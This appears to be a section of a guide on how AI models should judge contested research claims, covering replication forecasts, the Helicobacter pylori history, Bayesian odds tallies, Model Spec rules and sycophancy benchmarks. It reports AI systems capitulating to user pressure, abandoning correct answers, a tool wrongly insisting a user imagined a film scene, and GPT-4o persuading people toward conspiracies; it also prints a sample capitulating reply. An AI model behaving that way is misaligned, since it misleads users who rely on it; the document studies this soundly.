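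In 2025, the Center for Open Science started a public contest for automated forecasts of whether research claims would replicate. None of the 10 teams beat a score of 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third. In the last round, 61 per cent of the claims the models rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. The models' ratings therefore distinguished stronger claims from weaker ones, but the Center's results show that their most confident forecasts were much too confident. These figures use each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they are somewhat better than a user could expect in practice.

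The contest results don't separate language models from other methods, so they can't show how well a chat assistant would forecast. When asked about an untested finding, an assistant should normally keep its estimate between about 25 and 60 per cent, as in the table, unless the original evidence is unusually strong. It should also tell the user that the figure is a forecast, not a replication result.

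Language models are better at the related task of reanalysing a study's original data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a model tried this for 180 published studies and produced a usable estimate for 169. It reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 80 per cent of those, but closely matched the effect size in only 24 per cent. If a user can supply the data, an assistant may be able to catch a faulty analysis this way. It can't tell whether the original sample produced the result by chance, because that requires testing new participants.

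## Helicobacter pylori, a doubted claim that proved right

An assistant that doubted every surprising claim would have done well on precognition, cold fusion and ego depletion, so it helps to test the procedure on a true claim that most specialists once rejected. In the early 1980s, the pathologist Robin Warren and the trainee gastroenterologist Barry Marshall, both in Perth, Australia, proposed that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, causes gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining). They thought it probably also caused peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the stomach or in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. They were right, and won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

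### What specialists believed about ulcers

Most specialists thought that stomach acid caused ulcers, and they had good trials to support this. In *Cimetidine treatment of duodenal ulceration* (1978), ulcers healed in 84 per cent of patients on cimetidine, a drug that reduces acid, and in 38 per cent of those on a placebo. Doctors were also taught that nothing could live in a healthy stomach. Pathologists had occasionally reported spiral bacteria there since the nineteenth century, but a large study by Eddy Palmer in 1954 found none. Historians often blame Palmer for ending interest in the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) examined the literature from the decade before his study and found that researchers had already abandoned the idea.

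The cimetidine trials showed that reducing acid heals ulcers, but they did not show that acid is the first cause. If bacteria weaken the lining and acid then damages it, the drug should still work, and the ulcer should return when the patient stops taking it, as ulcers usually did. The trials therefore did little to distinguish acid alone from bacteria and acid together, though acid alone was the simpler theory. A fair prior for bacteria as a major cause of ulcers might have been 2 per cent. That is far higher than for precognition, because bacteria cause many diseases and a bacterium that could survive in the stomach would not violate any law of physics.

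### What the evidence supported at each date

The percentages below are rough judgements. The last column is for the claim that the bacterium is a major cause of ulcers, not the only one.

| Date | New evidence | Causes gastritis | Major cause of ulcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1983 | Scattered sightings of bacteria | 5% | 2% |
| June 1983 | Two letters in the *Lancet* | 30% | 5% |
| June 1984 | Study of 100 patients, and a British replication | 65% | 20% |
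| From July 1984 | Two researchers infect themselves | 90% | 25% |
| December 1988 | Double-blind trial | 95% | 75% |
| February 1994 | Further trials and the US consensus statement | 99% | 95% |

In a 1983 letter, Warren described bacteria in inflamed stomachs. In a letter printed with it, Marshall called their power to cause disease "unproven". Warren had already looked for counterexamples. He recalls in *The Discovery and Pathology of H pylori* (Warren, 1999) that he found 20 old samples from the lower stomach that colleagues had filed as normal. Only one contained the bacteria, and it showed gastritis that the first pathologist had miscoded.

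The full study, *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis* (Marshall and Warren, 1984), came a year later. It took samples from 100 patients who were having their stomachs examined and found the bacteria in 58. Of the 40 patients with active gastritis, 38 had the bacteria, compared with 2 of the 31 without inflammation. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers were infected. If infection had nothing to do with duodenal ulcers, the chance that all 13 would be infected was less than 1 in 2,000.

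That made chance a very unlikely explanation for the association, but the bacteria might simply have moved into stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall and Warren took their samples from intact tissue away from any ulcer, and the link with gastritis remained when they left out the ulcer patients. But 45 per cent of the patients without an ulcer were also infected, and Marshall and Warren acknowledged that a study of this kind cannot prove cause and effect. An assistant shown the paper in June 1984 should have said that the bacterium was real, that it might well cause gastritis, and that only a treatment trial could establish whether it caused ulcers.

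Marshall had no animal that he could infect to show that the bacteria came before the inflammation. In July 1984, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*, he had a technician scrape two dishes of the bacteria into beef broth, and he drank it. He developed acute gastritis, which he cured easily. Arthur Morris in New Zealand also infected himself and took years to get rid of the resulting chronic gastritis. Two volunteers is a very small sample, but their illnesses were strong evidence against the idea that the bacteria only follow inflammation.

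Going by Warren's account, neither man gave himself an ulcer. Yet *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD* (Kao, 2000) says that Marshall documented the formation of his stomach ulcers, and a popular article, *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* (Weintraub, 2010), makes the same claim in its title. An assistant that relied on either would have become more confident in the wrong claim.

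The evidence about ulcers changed most in 1988, when Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues published *Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori*. They randomly assigned 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers to eight weeks of cimetidine or a bismuth compound, with either an antibiotic or a placebo for the first ten days. The bacteria survived in every patient who took cimetidine with the placebo, but disappeared in 70 per cent of those who took bismuth with the antibiotic.

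| | Ulcers that healed | Healed ulcers that returned within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria persisted | 61% | 84% |
| Bacteria cleared | 92% | 21% |

The p-value for the difference in relapse was below .0001. Sellke and colleagues' formula gives a maximum Bayes factor of about 400 at .0001, and a higher maximum for smaller p-values. But the trial randomised which drugs patients took, not whether they lost the bacteria. Patients who lost the bacteria may have taken their tablets more reliably, and nearly all of them had taken bismuth, which might protect the stomach in some other way. The table of dates therefore uses a Bayes factor of only 9, which raises a probability of 25 per cent to 75 per cent.

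Later trials dealt with the bismuth problem. In 1993 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Effect of ranitidine and amoxicillin plus metronidazole*, a trial that combined two antibiotics with an acid-reducing drug, without bismuth. In February 1994, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health reported that clearing the infection cut the recurrence of ulcers to under 10 per cent in a year.

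The panel's statement, *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (NIH, 1994), recommended antibiotics for every infected patient with an ulcer. It called the causal link with gastritis "well established" but the link with ulcers harder to prove, since most infected people never develop one and researchers had no animal model. It also found no convincing case for treating infected people who had indigestion without an ulcer, so a user who cited it in 1994 as proof that antibiotics cure indigestion would have been wrong.

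### A check against hindsight

Anyone who fills in such a table today knows that the claim proved right, and may rate the early evidence too generously. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models* (Moore, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check. Its system retrieves the research abstracts published in a given year, passes up to 50 at a time to a language model, and prompts the model to judge which of two hypotheses they support. Scores range from 0, the strongest support for psychological stress as the cause of ulcers, to 100, the strongest support for bacteria.

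The score was mostly below 50 before 1984, and stayed at 75 or above from 1987, seven years before the NIH panel met. The right answer was surely in the model's training data, so its low early scores suggest that it was assessing the abstracts it was given. The scores did not just follow the number of papers either, because when Moore and colleagues only counted how often abstracts mentioned each cause alongside ulcers, bacteria did not lead until 2001. The system also never favoured the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, so it does not simply score newer hypotheses higher.

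The test was easier than the real dispute, because the main rival explanation in the 1980s was acid, not stress. A score of 75 also does not mean a probability of 75 per cent. Still, the result makes it less likely that the rise in the table comes from hindsight. Ordinary chat assistants did worse at the same task. When Moore and colleagues asked five of them to use only references from before a given date, just 15 to 25 per cent of the references were genuine and free of errors.

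### Persecution or reasonable doubt

In the popular version of the story, a closed-minded profession mocked two outsiders until they were proved right. Kao writes that doctors "widely ridiculed" the discovery, and Weintraub writes that the medical elite "didn't want to hear otherwise". Some first-hand evidence supports this. The microbe researcher Martin Blaser, quoted in The Biomedical Scientist's *Acute gastritis and Nobel Prize*, called the theory "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard" and thought Marshall was a madman. Warren recalls that the *Lancet* held up the 1984 paper for months because its editor could not find reviewers who believed it.

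The physician Kimball Atwood disputes the moral of the story in Science-Based Medicine's *H Pylori Plausibility and Greek Tragedy*. He points out that acid-reducing treatment healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, against about 30 per cent on placebo, so the accepted theory rested on data and not just on habit. Earlier researchers had seen the bacteria only occasionally, and nobody had grown them. Doctors needed flexible endoscopes to collect good samples from living patients, and microbiologists needed methods for culturing bacteria that grow slowly and need low oxygen. Marshall and Warren's laboratory gave up on its first 34 cultures too early, and succeeded only when a later one stayed in the incubator over an Easter holiday.

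The dates mostly support Atwood. The *Lancet* printed the first letters in 1983, and its reviewers did not believe Marshall and Warren's paper until they had independent data. Marshall and Warren had asked Martin Skirrow, a leading British authority on similar bacteria, for help. His laboratory ran a short series of its own and sent the results to the journal, which published the paper unaltered two weeks later. The consensus statement came ten years after that paper. By Moore and colleagues' dating, specialists took 13 years to accept that a papillomavirus causes cervical cancer and about 15 to accept that a misfolded protein causes the sheep disease scrapie.

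Some sceptics also changed their minds. Walter Peterson, a gastroenterologist, told Good Morning America that Marshall came across as a zealot and called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia". Peterson later wrote a chapter with Marshall for a book on the bacterium's discovery.

Doubt was reasonable in 1983 and 1984, but the ridicule was not. After the 1988 trial, doubt was much harder to justify, and each further year of delay harmed patients whose ulcers kept returning.

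Atwood himself describes a case that fits the persecution story better. John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958 and eventually claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients. His treatment probably worked, but an American journal rejected his paper, the Greek authorities refused to approve the drug, and a disciplinary committee fined him. He died in 1980.

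The procedure would also have given Lykoudis's claim a low probability. He had no control group, did not record each patient's outcome, and never identified a bacterium. But in 1967 he proposed a trial in which 50 patients would receive his drug and 50 the usual treatment. He wrote that he could understand the refusal to approve his drug but not the refusal to test it, and he was right. A trial of that size would almost certainly have detected a difference in relapse like the one found in 1988. Even when evidence is weighed carefully, a true claim can stay at a low probability for decades if nobody runs the decisive test, which is another reason for an assistant to say what that test would be.

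### Why confidence in this claim kept rising

Other laboratories could check that the bacterium existed with a microscope and a silver stain, and Skirrow's did so before the main paper was in print. Marshall and Warren could also explain why earlier searches had failed. Some researchers had cultured stomach juice, which kills bacteria, but this species lives under the mucus, where conditions are nearly neutral. Others had cultured tissue without reducing the oxygen. Anyone who doubted these explanations could test them by trying the new method.

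This also gave the claim part of a mechanism, since it explained how an organism could survive in an acid stomach. The bacterium also produces ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it. The mechanism was still incomplete in 1994, when the NIH panel could only list possible ways for bacteria in the stomach to cause an ulcer in the duodenum. The panel still recommended treatment, because trials had shown that it worked.

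The effect also held up in a better-controlled, double-blind trial, and relapses became even rarer as doctors found drugs that cleared the infection more reliably. By contrast, Bem's effect disappeared when researchers tightened the controls, and cold fusion researchers still had no experiment that worked on demand after three decades.

### "They doubted Marshall too"

A user whose claim meets scepticism may reply that specialists doubted Marshall too. This is true, and it shows that specialists can be wrong, but it does not make the user's claim more probable. Specialists doubt nearly all false claims of this kind and only some of the true ones, so their doubt is, if anything, slight evidence against a claim.

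The comparison feels persuasive because people remember the doubted claims that succeeded. Suppose specialists reject 1,000 claims, of which 10 are true. Forty years later, 8 of the true ones are famous, along with 5 of the 990 false ones. Someone who knows only the famous cases will think that rejected claims are right about 60 per cent of the time, when the real figure is 1 per cent.

The forgotten cases include other theories of infection. Early in the twentieth century, some psychiatrists became convinced that bacteria in the mouth caused insanity, and had patients' teeth, tonsils and colons removed. Atwood recalls that as a medical student in the 1970s he would have bet on an infectious cause for Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. More than 30 years later, nobody had found one. Over the same period researchers did find bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease and Lyme disease, so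 the idea of a hidden infection was not absurd, but each claim needed its own evidence.

Someone could even use the argument against Marshall. In the peer-reviewed paper *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, Dong (2026) denies that the bacterium causes ulcers and blames psychological stress. Dong points out that many patients are uninfected, and that about 20 per cent of ulcers return after treatment, more than reinfection can explain. Both points show that ulcers have other causes, and the NIH panel had already identified anti-inflammatory painkillers as one. But Dong accepts that clearing the bacteria prevents about 80 per cent of relapses, as one would expect if they are a major cause. His theory of stomach ulcers relies on "submucosal nodes" that he describes as hypothetical.

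An assistant shown this paper should keep its confidence in the bacterial theory at about 95 per cent or higher. If the user replies that specialists doubted Marshall too, the assistant can ask for the kind of evidence Marshall later produced. Here, that would be a controlled trial in which treating stress prevents relapses in patients whose infection is left untreated.

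## Explaining the judgement and answering objections

An assistant has to include enough of its reasoning for the user to check it and object to a particular step. "Precognition is very unlikely" is a fair conclusion, but on its own it doesn't show the user whether the assistant weighed the evidence or ignored it.

### The parts of a good answer

A full answer has six parts. The table shows them for a user who cites the 2010 meta-analysis on ego depletion.

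| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What the source found | "It pooled many experiments, and people's self-control was clearly worse after they had just used it." |
| What it gets right | "Half an hour or more of hard mental work probably does weaken self-control a little." |
| Where the claim stands | "Three large projects have since tested brief tasks, and they found a tiny effect at most." |
| How confident the assistant is | "I think it's very unlikely that a few minutes of self-control makes much difference afterwards." |
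| Which standard it applied | "I trust large studies with public plans more than an average of published ones, because journals favour positive results." |
| What would change its mind | "A preregistered project in many laboratories that used brief tasks and found at least half the 2010 effect." |

The order can vary. Someone who asks a yes-or-no question should get the verdict first, and a casual question may not need all six parts. If the source gets nothing relevant to the claim right, the assistant should leave that part out instead of inventing praise.

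The last part commits the assistant in advance, much as the Transparent Psi Project's panel committed itself by approving a conclusion for each possible outcome. The assistant must name a result that a real study could produce, because if it asked only for "convincing evidence", it could decide afterwards that nothing was convincing.

### A standard the user can check

A user who believes in psi may suspect that the assistant demands strict methods only when it dislikes the conclusion. The assistant can respond by stating its standard without mentioning psi, such as "I treat an effect as established when separate teams have found it in studies with enough participants and little room to pick favourable results."

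The assistant can then apply the rule to other claims, including some it might be expected to like. Anchoring passes, but ego depletion after brief tasks fails, though many psychologists believed in it for years. The bacterial theory of ulcers would have failed in June 1984 and passed by 1994, so the assistant should admit that the rule sometimes delays acceptance of a true claim.

The user can also test the assistant by presenting the same evidence for a different claim, such as that a new memory course works. The assistant can reasonably give this claim a higher probability, because its prior for the claim was higher. But its description of the evidence's strengths and weaknesses should stay the same. This is easier to check if the assistant states its prior separately: "I doubted precognition more than I'd doubt a memory course, because so much evidence shows that causes come before effects."

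### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 it released a new version, organised around five values that include honesty and human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

The new version of the Model Spec keeps objectivity as one of its stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference from what it thinks the user wants to hear. This is because an explicit instruction keeps a change of factual stance visible, as OpenAI had explained in March in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). So a user who writes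 "argue for precognition as a believer would" should get that argument, but one who pastes in Bem's paper and only sounds hopeful should get the same facts as a user who sounds sceptical.

The October 2025 version contains more detailed rules. In it, OpenAI (2025) asked its models to do the following:

- On factual questions, use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
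- Where views differ, describe the significant ones fairly, give the best arguments for each, and divide attention according to their acceptance and evidential support.
- Where no valid opposing view exists, answer plainly, without false neutrality or excessive qualification.
- Keep the facts the same however the user phrases the question, and never change position solely to agree with the user.

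In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an older one and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, so most of these rules probably still apply.

The last rule doesn't prevent every kind of capitulation. An assistant that defers to Bem because he was a Cornell professor isn't changing its position solely to agree with the user, so it could follow the rule and still overrate the paper. The second rule has a different problem, because specialists' acceptance of a theory may not match the evidence for it. After Marshall's 1988 trial, the evidence that bacteria caused ulcers was much stronger than the theory's acceptance among specialists suggested. In such a case, the assistant should base its estimate on the evidence and report separately that most specialists disagree.

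OpenAI also asks its models not to take over the user's judgement. Under the new text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, GPT may raise relevant information that might change a user's mind, but may not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's actual decision. An assistant should therefore mention a failed replication even if the user didn't ask about it, and let the user decide what to believe.

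These rules are targets, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. In earlier tests, OpenAI measured compliance at 72 per cent for GPT-4o and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the Spec as a whole, so they don't measure how well either model handles contested evidence.

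### Fairness to minority views and false balance

If an assistant gives psi's supporters one paragraph and its critics another, and then stops, the user will probably think the question is close. If it leaves the supporters out, the user can't recognise their arguments or see why they fail. OpenAI's rule about proportionate attention helps with this, but an assistant shouldn't apply it by counting words, because it takes several sentences to explain a ganzfeld experiment and only one to say that most psychologists doubt the result. The assistant can spend most of an answer on the minority view as long as it tells the user plainly where the evidence points.

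Even a plain statement may not be enough. In a 2016 study of false balance, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how a panel of economists had divided on various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. They were worse than those who saw only the numbers at telling which questions the economists largely agreed on and which split them. An assistant can reduce this risk by connecting the arguments instead of listing them side by side: "Supporters point to the average of 90 experiments, but a larger and stricter test didn't find the effect that average predicts."

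A defender of minority views could object that giving views attention in proportion to their acceptance helps a mistaken majority stay wrong, as it might have done with ulcers in 1984. This is a good reason to describe a minority view accurately and name the study that would test it, but not to consider the view more likely to be true. How much space the view deserves also depends on the question. A general answer about ulcers needs at most a sentence on Dong's theory of psychological stress, but a user who brings Dong's paper should get a full reply to it.

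### One message and three replies

Suppose a user writes, "The 2015 meta-analysis of precognition covered 90 experiments and found overwhelming evidence. The lead author is a Cornell professor. Isn't it time to admit it's real?" This is the analysis by Bem and three colleagues, first published in 2015 and revised in 2016. A capitulating assistant might reply:

> You make a strong point. Ninety experiments and a Cornell professor are about as good as evidence gets. Scientists remain divided, but the evidence increasingly suggests that precognition is real.

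The second sentence treats the number of studies and the author's post as if they measured the quality of the evidence. "Scientists remain divided" is literally true, since a few psychologists do accept psi, but it suggests an even split. The reply also omits the failed Transparent Psi Project, which matters more than anything in it. A dismissive assistant might reply:

> Precognition is pseudoscience. No credible scientist takes it seriously, and critics debunked Bem's work years ago. I'd suggest looking for more reliable sources.

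This reply ends closer to the truth, but its second sentence is false. Fifteen researchers who interpreted Bem's results as psi joined the project's panel, and *American Psychologist* published Cardeña's favourable review. "Debunked" gives the user nothing to look up. The user could easily disprove the remark about credible scientists and then distrust the correct conclusion as well. A sound reply would be longer:

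> I think precognition is very unlikely to be real. The paper pooled 90 experiments and found a small average effect that luck alone doesn't explain, but selective reporting might. One correction for selective reporting shrinks the effect almost to nothing, while most of the others leave some of it. Bem and other researchers on both sides later helped design a much stricter test with over 2,000 people. Participants guessed right 49.9 per cent of the time, when the meta-analysis would predict nearly 52. Bem's academic position is a good reason to read his work, but it isn't extra evidence beyond his experiments. I'd doubt any effect that shows up in an average of small studies and disappears in a large, strict one. The popular idea that resisting temptation quickly uses up willpower has the same problem. I'd change my mind about precognition if several independent laboratories found it under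 the stricter conditions.

The sentence about selective reporting mentions that most corrections leave some of the effect, which helps the other side. Without that fact, a user who knows the paper could accuse the assistant of picking the most hostile test. Comparing 49.9 with nearly 52 per cent shows that the later result contradicts the meta-analysis and doesn't merely fall short of significance. The remark about willpower shows the user the same standard applied to a claim unrelated to psi.

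### Two further turns

Suppose the user replies, "Ninety experiments can't all be wrong. I have a doctorate in statistics, and small studies can show bigger effects because researchers run them more carefully, not because of bias."

The first sentence repeats the opening message, so it should not change the assistant's estimate. It may still show that the assistant explained something badly. Here, the assistant could add that the experiments needn't all be wrong, because publishing the lucky ones more often would be enough to create a small positive average.

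The assistant can't verify the user's doctorate. Even if the claim is true, the user's opinion rests on a meta-analysis the assistant has already counted. The assistant should ask what the user found in the data, since a statistician may well have noticed something useful. It shouldn't quiz the user about the doctorate or become more agreeable because of it.

The point about small studies is new and partly right. Bem and colleagues make a similar argument. The assistant should acknowledge what is right about it: "That's fair. Small studies can differ for reasons other than bias, so I'd rely less on that correction. But this doesn't explain why the large test found nothing, so my overall view changes only slightly."

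The user then cites new data: "A preregistered study in 2025 with 127,000 trials got a significant result, p = .013." This is the second online study by Walleczek and colleagues. An assistant should look it up before replying, and will find that participants scored 49.65 per cent. That is below chance, so it counts against the claim that people guess right more often than they would by chance.

The user could say that participants sensed the erotic pictures and avoided them. That is a different claim, and the larger third study in the same paper found no sign of it. The assistant should thank the user for the study, confirm that the result was significant, and explain both points.

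### A running tally in odds

Keeping a tally helps an assistant avoid drifting towards the user's view over several turns. The tally below follows a modest version of the claim, that people guess the curtain correctly 51 per cent of the time. The starting odds and the factors are rough judgements.

| Evidence or argument | Change | Odds for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1 to 1,000 |
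| Meta-analysis | × 3 | 1 to 333 |
| The professor's standing | × 1 | 1 to 333 |
| Transparent Psi Project | ÷ 50 | 1 to 17,000 |
| Repetition | × 1 | 1 to 17,000 |
| Claimed doctorate | × 1 | 1 to 17,000 |
| Argument about small studies | Meta-analysis now counts × 4 | 1 to 12,500 |
| Second online study | ÷ 2 | 1 to 25,000 |

Bem and colleagues reported a Bayes factor of about 5 billion, but this judgement uses a factor of 3 to allow for bias. If there is a one in three chance that selective reporting or another shared fault would produce such an average without any precognition, the data can be at most three times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false. The user's argument makes bias a less likely explanation, so the chance falls to one in four and the factor rises to 4. When a user offers a new argument about old data, the assistant should revise the earlier row, because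 adding a new one would count the data twice.

The same rule limits the evidence against the claim. At face value, the Transparent Psi Project favours chance over a hit rate of 51 per cent by about 10,000 to 1. But if there is a one in 50 chance that an unnoticed fault hid a real effect, the project can't reduce the odds of the claim by more than a factor of 50. The online study used the same kind of experiment and shared a leading researcher, so the same fault could easily recur there. If it would recur half the time, the online study only halves the remaining odds, despite its size.

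The tally also lets the user check for prejudice against psi, because the same evidence would make a claim that nobody finds strange improbable too. If a claim about a memory course had a prior of 30 per cent and exactly the same evidence as the first four rows, its odds would fall from 3 to 7 down to 9 to 350, a probability of about 2.5 per cent.

The user might send ten supportive papers. Suppose each would certainly be positive if the claim were true, and would be positive 20 per cent of the time if the claim were false and the study sound. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that makes a study positive whatever the truth. A single paper then has a 28 per cent chance of being positive when the claim is false (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), so its Bayes factor is 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6. How much the other nine add depends on whether the papers have separate flaws or might all share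 one, such as the same faulty software.

| Positive papers | Combined Bayes factor, separate flaws | Combined Bayes factor, one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 46 | 9.3 |
| 10 | about 340,000 | 10 |

With a shared flaw, the total can never exceed 10, because there is always a one in ten chance that the flaw produced every result. An eleventh paper of the same kind adds almost nothing, but one that rules out the flaw multiplies the total by 5. The assistant should therefore ask whether the papers share a laboratory, a dataset, a method or an incentive to publish positive results. It can then tell the user which kind of new study would add the most.

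### When to concede and when to defer

The assistant should concede a point as soon as the user shows that the point is right, and say what follows from it. If the assistant had written that every correction for bias removes the effect, and the user showed that most don't, it should admit the mistake without a long apology. Sometimes the conclusion has to change a lot. If the user showed that the Transparent Psi Project's software had failed to record correct guesses, the assistant would have to remove the project's row. Leaving the online study aside, the odds would return to 1 to 250.

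If the user only keeps insisting, the assistant can stop arguing. In a sample exchange from OpenAI, a user declares that the Earth is flat, and the model answers that the claim contradicts the scientific consensus but that it isn't there to persuade anyone. That reply suits a user who has offered no reasons, but it would be a poor answer to someone who had presented a paper.

On some matters the user knows more than the assistant. Mike Caulfield, who is building an AI tool that looks up film scenes, gives an example in *“AI sycophancy” is not always harmful*. While watching *Romancing the Stone*, he described a scene in which a woman beats up Danny DeVito's character. The tool insisted that he had imagined the scene, although it was on his television at the time. But he does want the tool to correct him when he mixes up two characters or gets a title wrong, so a rule of always believing the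 user would also fail.

The tool should have believed him because he was watching the film, while it had only descriptions to go on. Suppose it gave the scene a 10 per cent chance of existing because it could find no description of the scene. If a person watching the film is 100 times more likely to report the scene when it is there than when it isn't, his report raises the probability to about 92 per cent. The report would be much weaker evidence if he were recalling a film he saw 20 years ago.

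The same reasoning applies to recent facts. Caulfield complains that Claude Code, a programming assistant, keeps "correcting" the names of new AI models to older ones. If a user has last week's journal open and quotes a result from it, the assistant should not deny that the paper exists just because it doesn't remember the paper.

An assistant can accept a user's observation without accepting the user's explanation of it. In another of OpenAI's flat-Earth examples, the user says that the horizon looks flat. The assistant agrees, explains that the Earth is too large for its curve to be obvious from the ground, and points out that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts.

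A user might similarly tell an assistant about dreaming of an accident the night before it happened. The assistant should normally accept that the user had the dream, though people can later remember a dream as closer to the event than it was. The assistant can then explain how often such matches would happen by chance. If one dream in 10,000 resembles the next day's events and a person remembers one dream a night, that person has about a 3.6 per cent chance of at least one match in a year. In a city of a million people, about 36,000 would have such a dream every year.

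### Words and numbers for uncertainty

The sound reply called precognition "very unlikely" and gave no percentage. That follows the 2025 Model Spec, in which OpenAI asked models to express uncertainty in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless someone requests them. Ordinary language is easier to read, but people interpret the same phrase differently.

In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested this on readers in 24 countries, using sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent. Readers tended to read such phrases as meaning something closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, but less so when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the phrase. A user who reads "very unlikely" may therefore think of 20 per cent when the assistant means less than 1 per cent.

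In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that people trusted a figure only slightly less when it came with a numerical range. A verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. Some writers avoid numbers for fear of losing readers' trust, but these experiments give little reason for that fear.

Wording also affects how much people trust an AI's answers. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length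 didn't improve accuracy. An assistant that adds a lot of background to a doubtful conclusion may therefore make it seem firmer than it is.

These results favour using a phrase and a rough number together, such as "very unlikely, meaning well under 1 in 100", when the difference could affect what the user does. An assistant that follows OpenAI's default can use the phrase alone and offer the number. It should avoid figures such as 0.004 per cent, because the factors in the tally are too rough to support them.

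### What changes people's minds

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) is the best-known evidence that a conversation with an AI can correct a firmly held belief. In the study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the change was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated all but one true.

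This is apparently the paper that *Science* flagged in June 2026, so an assistant should read the notice before citing the result.

Later experiments suggest why the conversations worked. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that the effect largely disappeared when they told the model to argue without evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues, including the same three researchers, found in 2025 that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. So an assistant probably does more good by answering a user's specific evidence than by sounding friendly or authoritative.

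But facts and apparent facts can also mislead people. In 2026, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and people rated it more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at spreading the false belief. In a study published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, including Rand, tested 19 models on political questions with nearly 77,000 people. The most persuasive replies were dense with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

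These studies share several authors and methods, so they aren't fully independent confirmations. They also measured how much beliefs changed, which is a poor test of success when the evidence is contested. Someone who gives precognition a probability of 60 per cent should lower it substantially after hearing about the Transparent Psi Project, but someone who gives ego depletion after long mental work a probability of 80 per cent should hardly change their estimate. An assistant that tries to maximise persuasion would push both of them equally hard. An assistant should instead give each user a few accurate facts that bear on their own evidence, including any that support it.

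## Testing whether an assistant does this well

An assistant that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on the usual tests for capitulation. A fair test therefore has to include cases where the assistant should change its answer, and measure whether the change is the right size.

### Resisting pressure and using evidence

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) distinguishes two properties. A model is pressure-independent if its answer stays the same when someone adds an assertion of authority to the prompt. It is evidence-responsive if its answer changes when the supporting material changes. A model that ignores everything except the question is pressure-independent but not evidence-responsive, so a test has to check both. Even a change in the wrong direction counts as responsive under this definition, so a test-maker should also decide in advance which way the answer should move and how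 far.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested how often four small open models abandoned correct answers under pushback and corrected wrong ones when given evidence. If a model answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. If it answered wrongly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5 per cent of its correct answers when challenged and corrected 60.7 per cent of its errors when given the notes. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 17.1 and 53.7 per cent. A test of resistance alone would rate Qwen3 highly but miss its lower correction rate.

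The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On one fact-checking dataset, this made Llama give in 32.9 percentage points less often, but notes also corrected its errors 53.7 points less often. Training the models to accept corrections as well helped, but a trade-off remained in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used system prompts instead of training.

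Every note in this experiment supported the right answer, so a model that accepted any document would have got a perfect score for updating. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) built CoPE-Bench, a test in which the user and a document can support different answers. Each question has six versions. One contains the question alone, two add a user who is right or wrong, and two add a passage that agrees or disagrees with the model's answer. In the last version, the user supports one wrong answer and the passage supports another, so the reply shows whether the model kept its own answer, followed the user or followed the passage. One unmodified model followed the passage 44.0 per cent of the time and the user 22.5 per cent.

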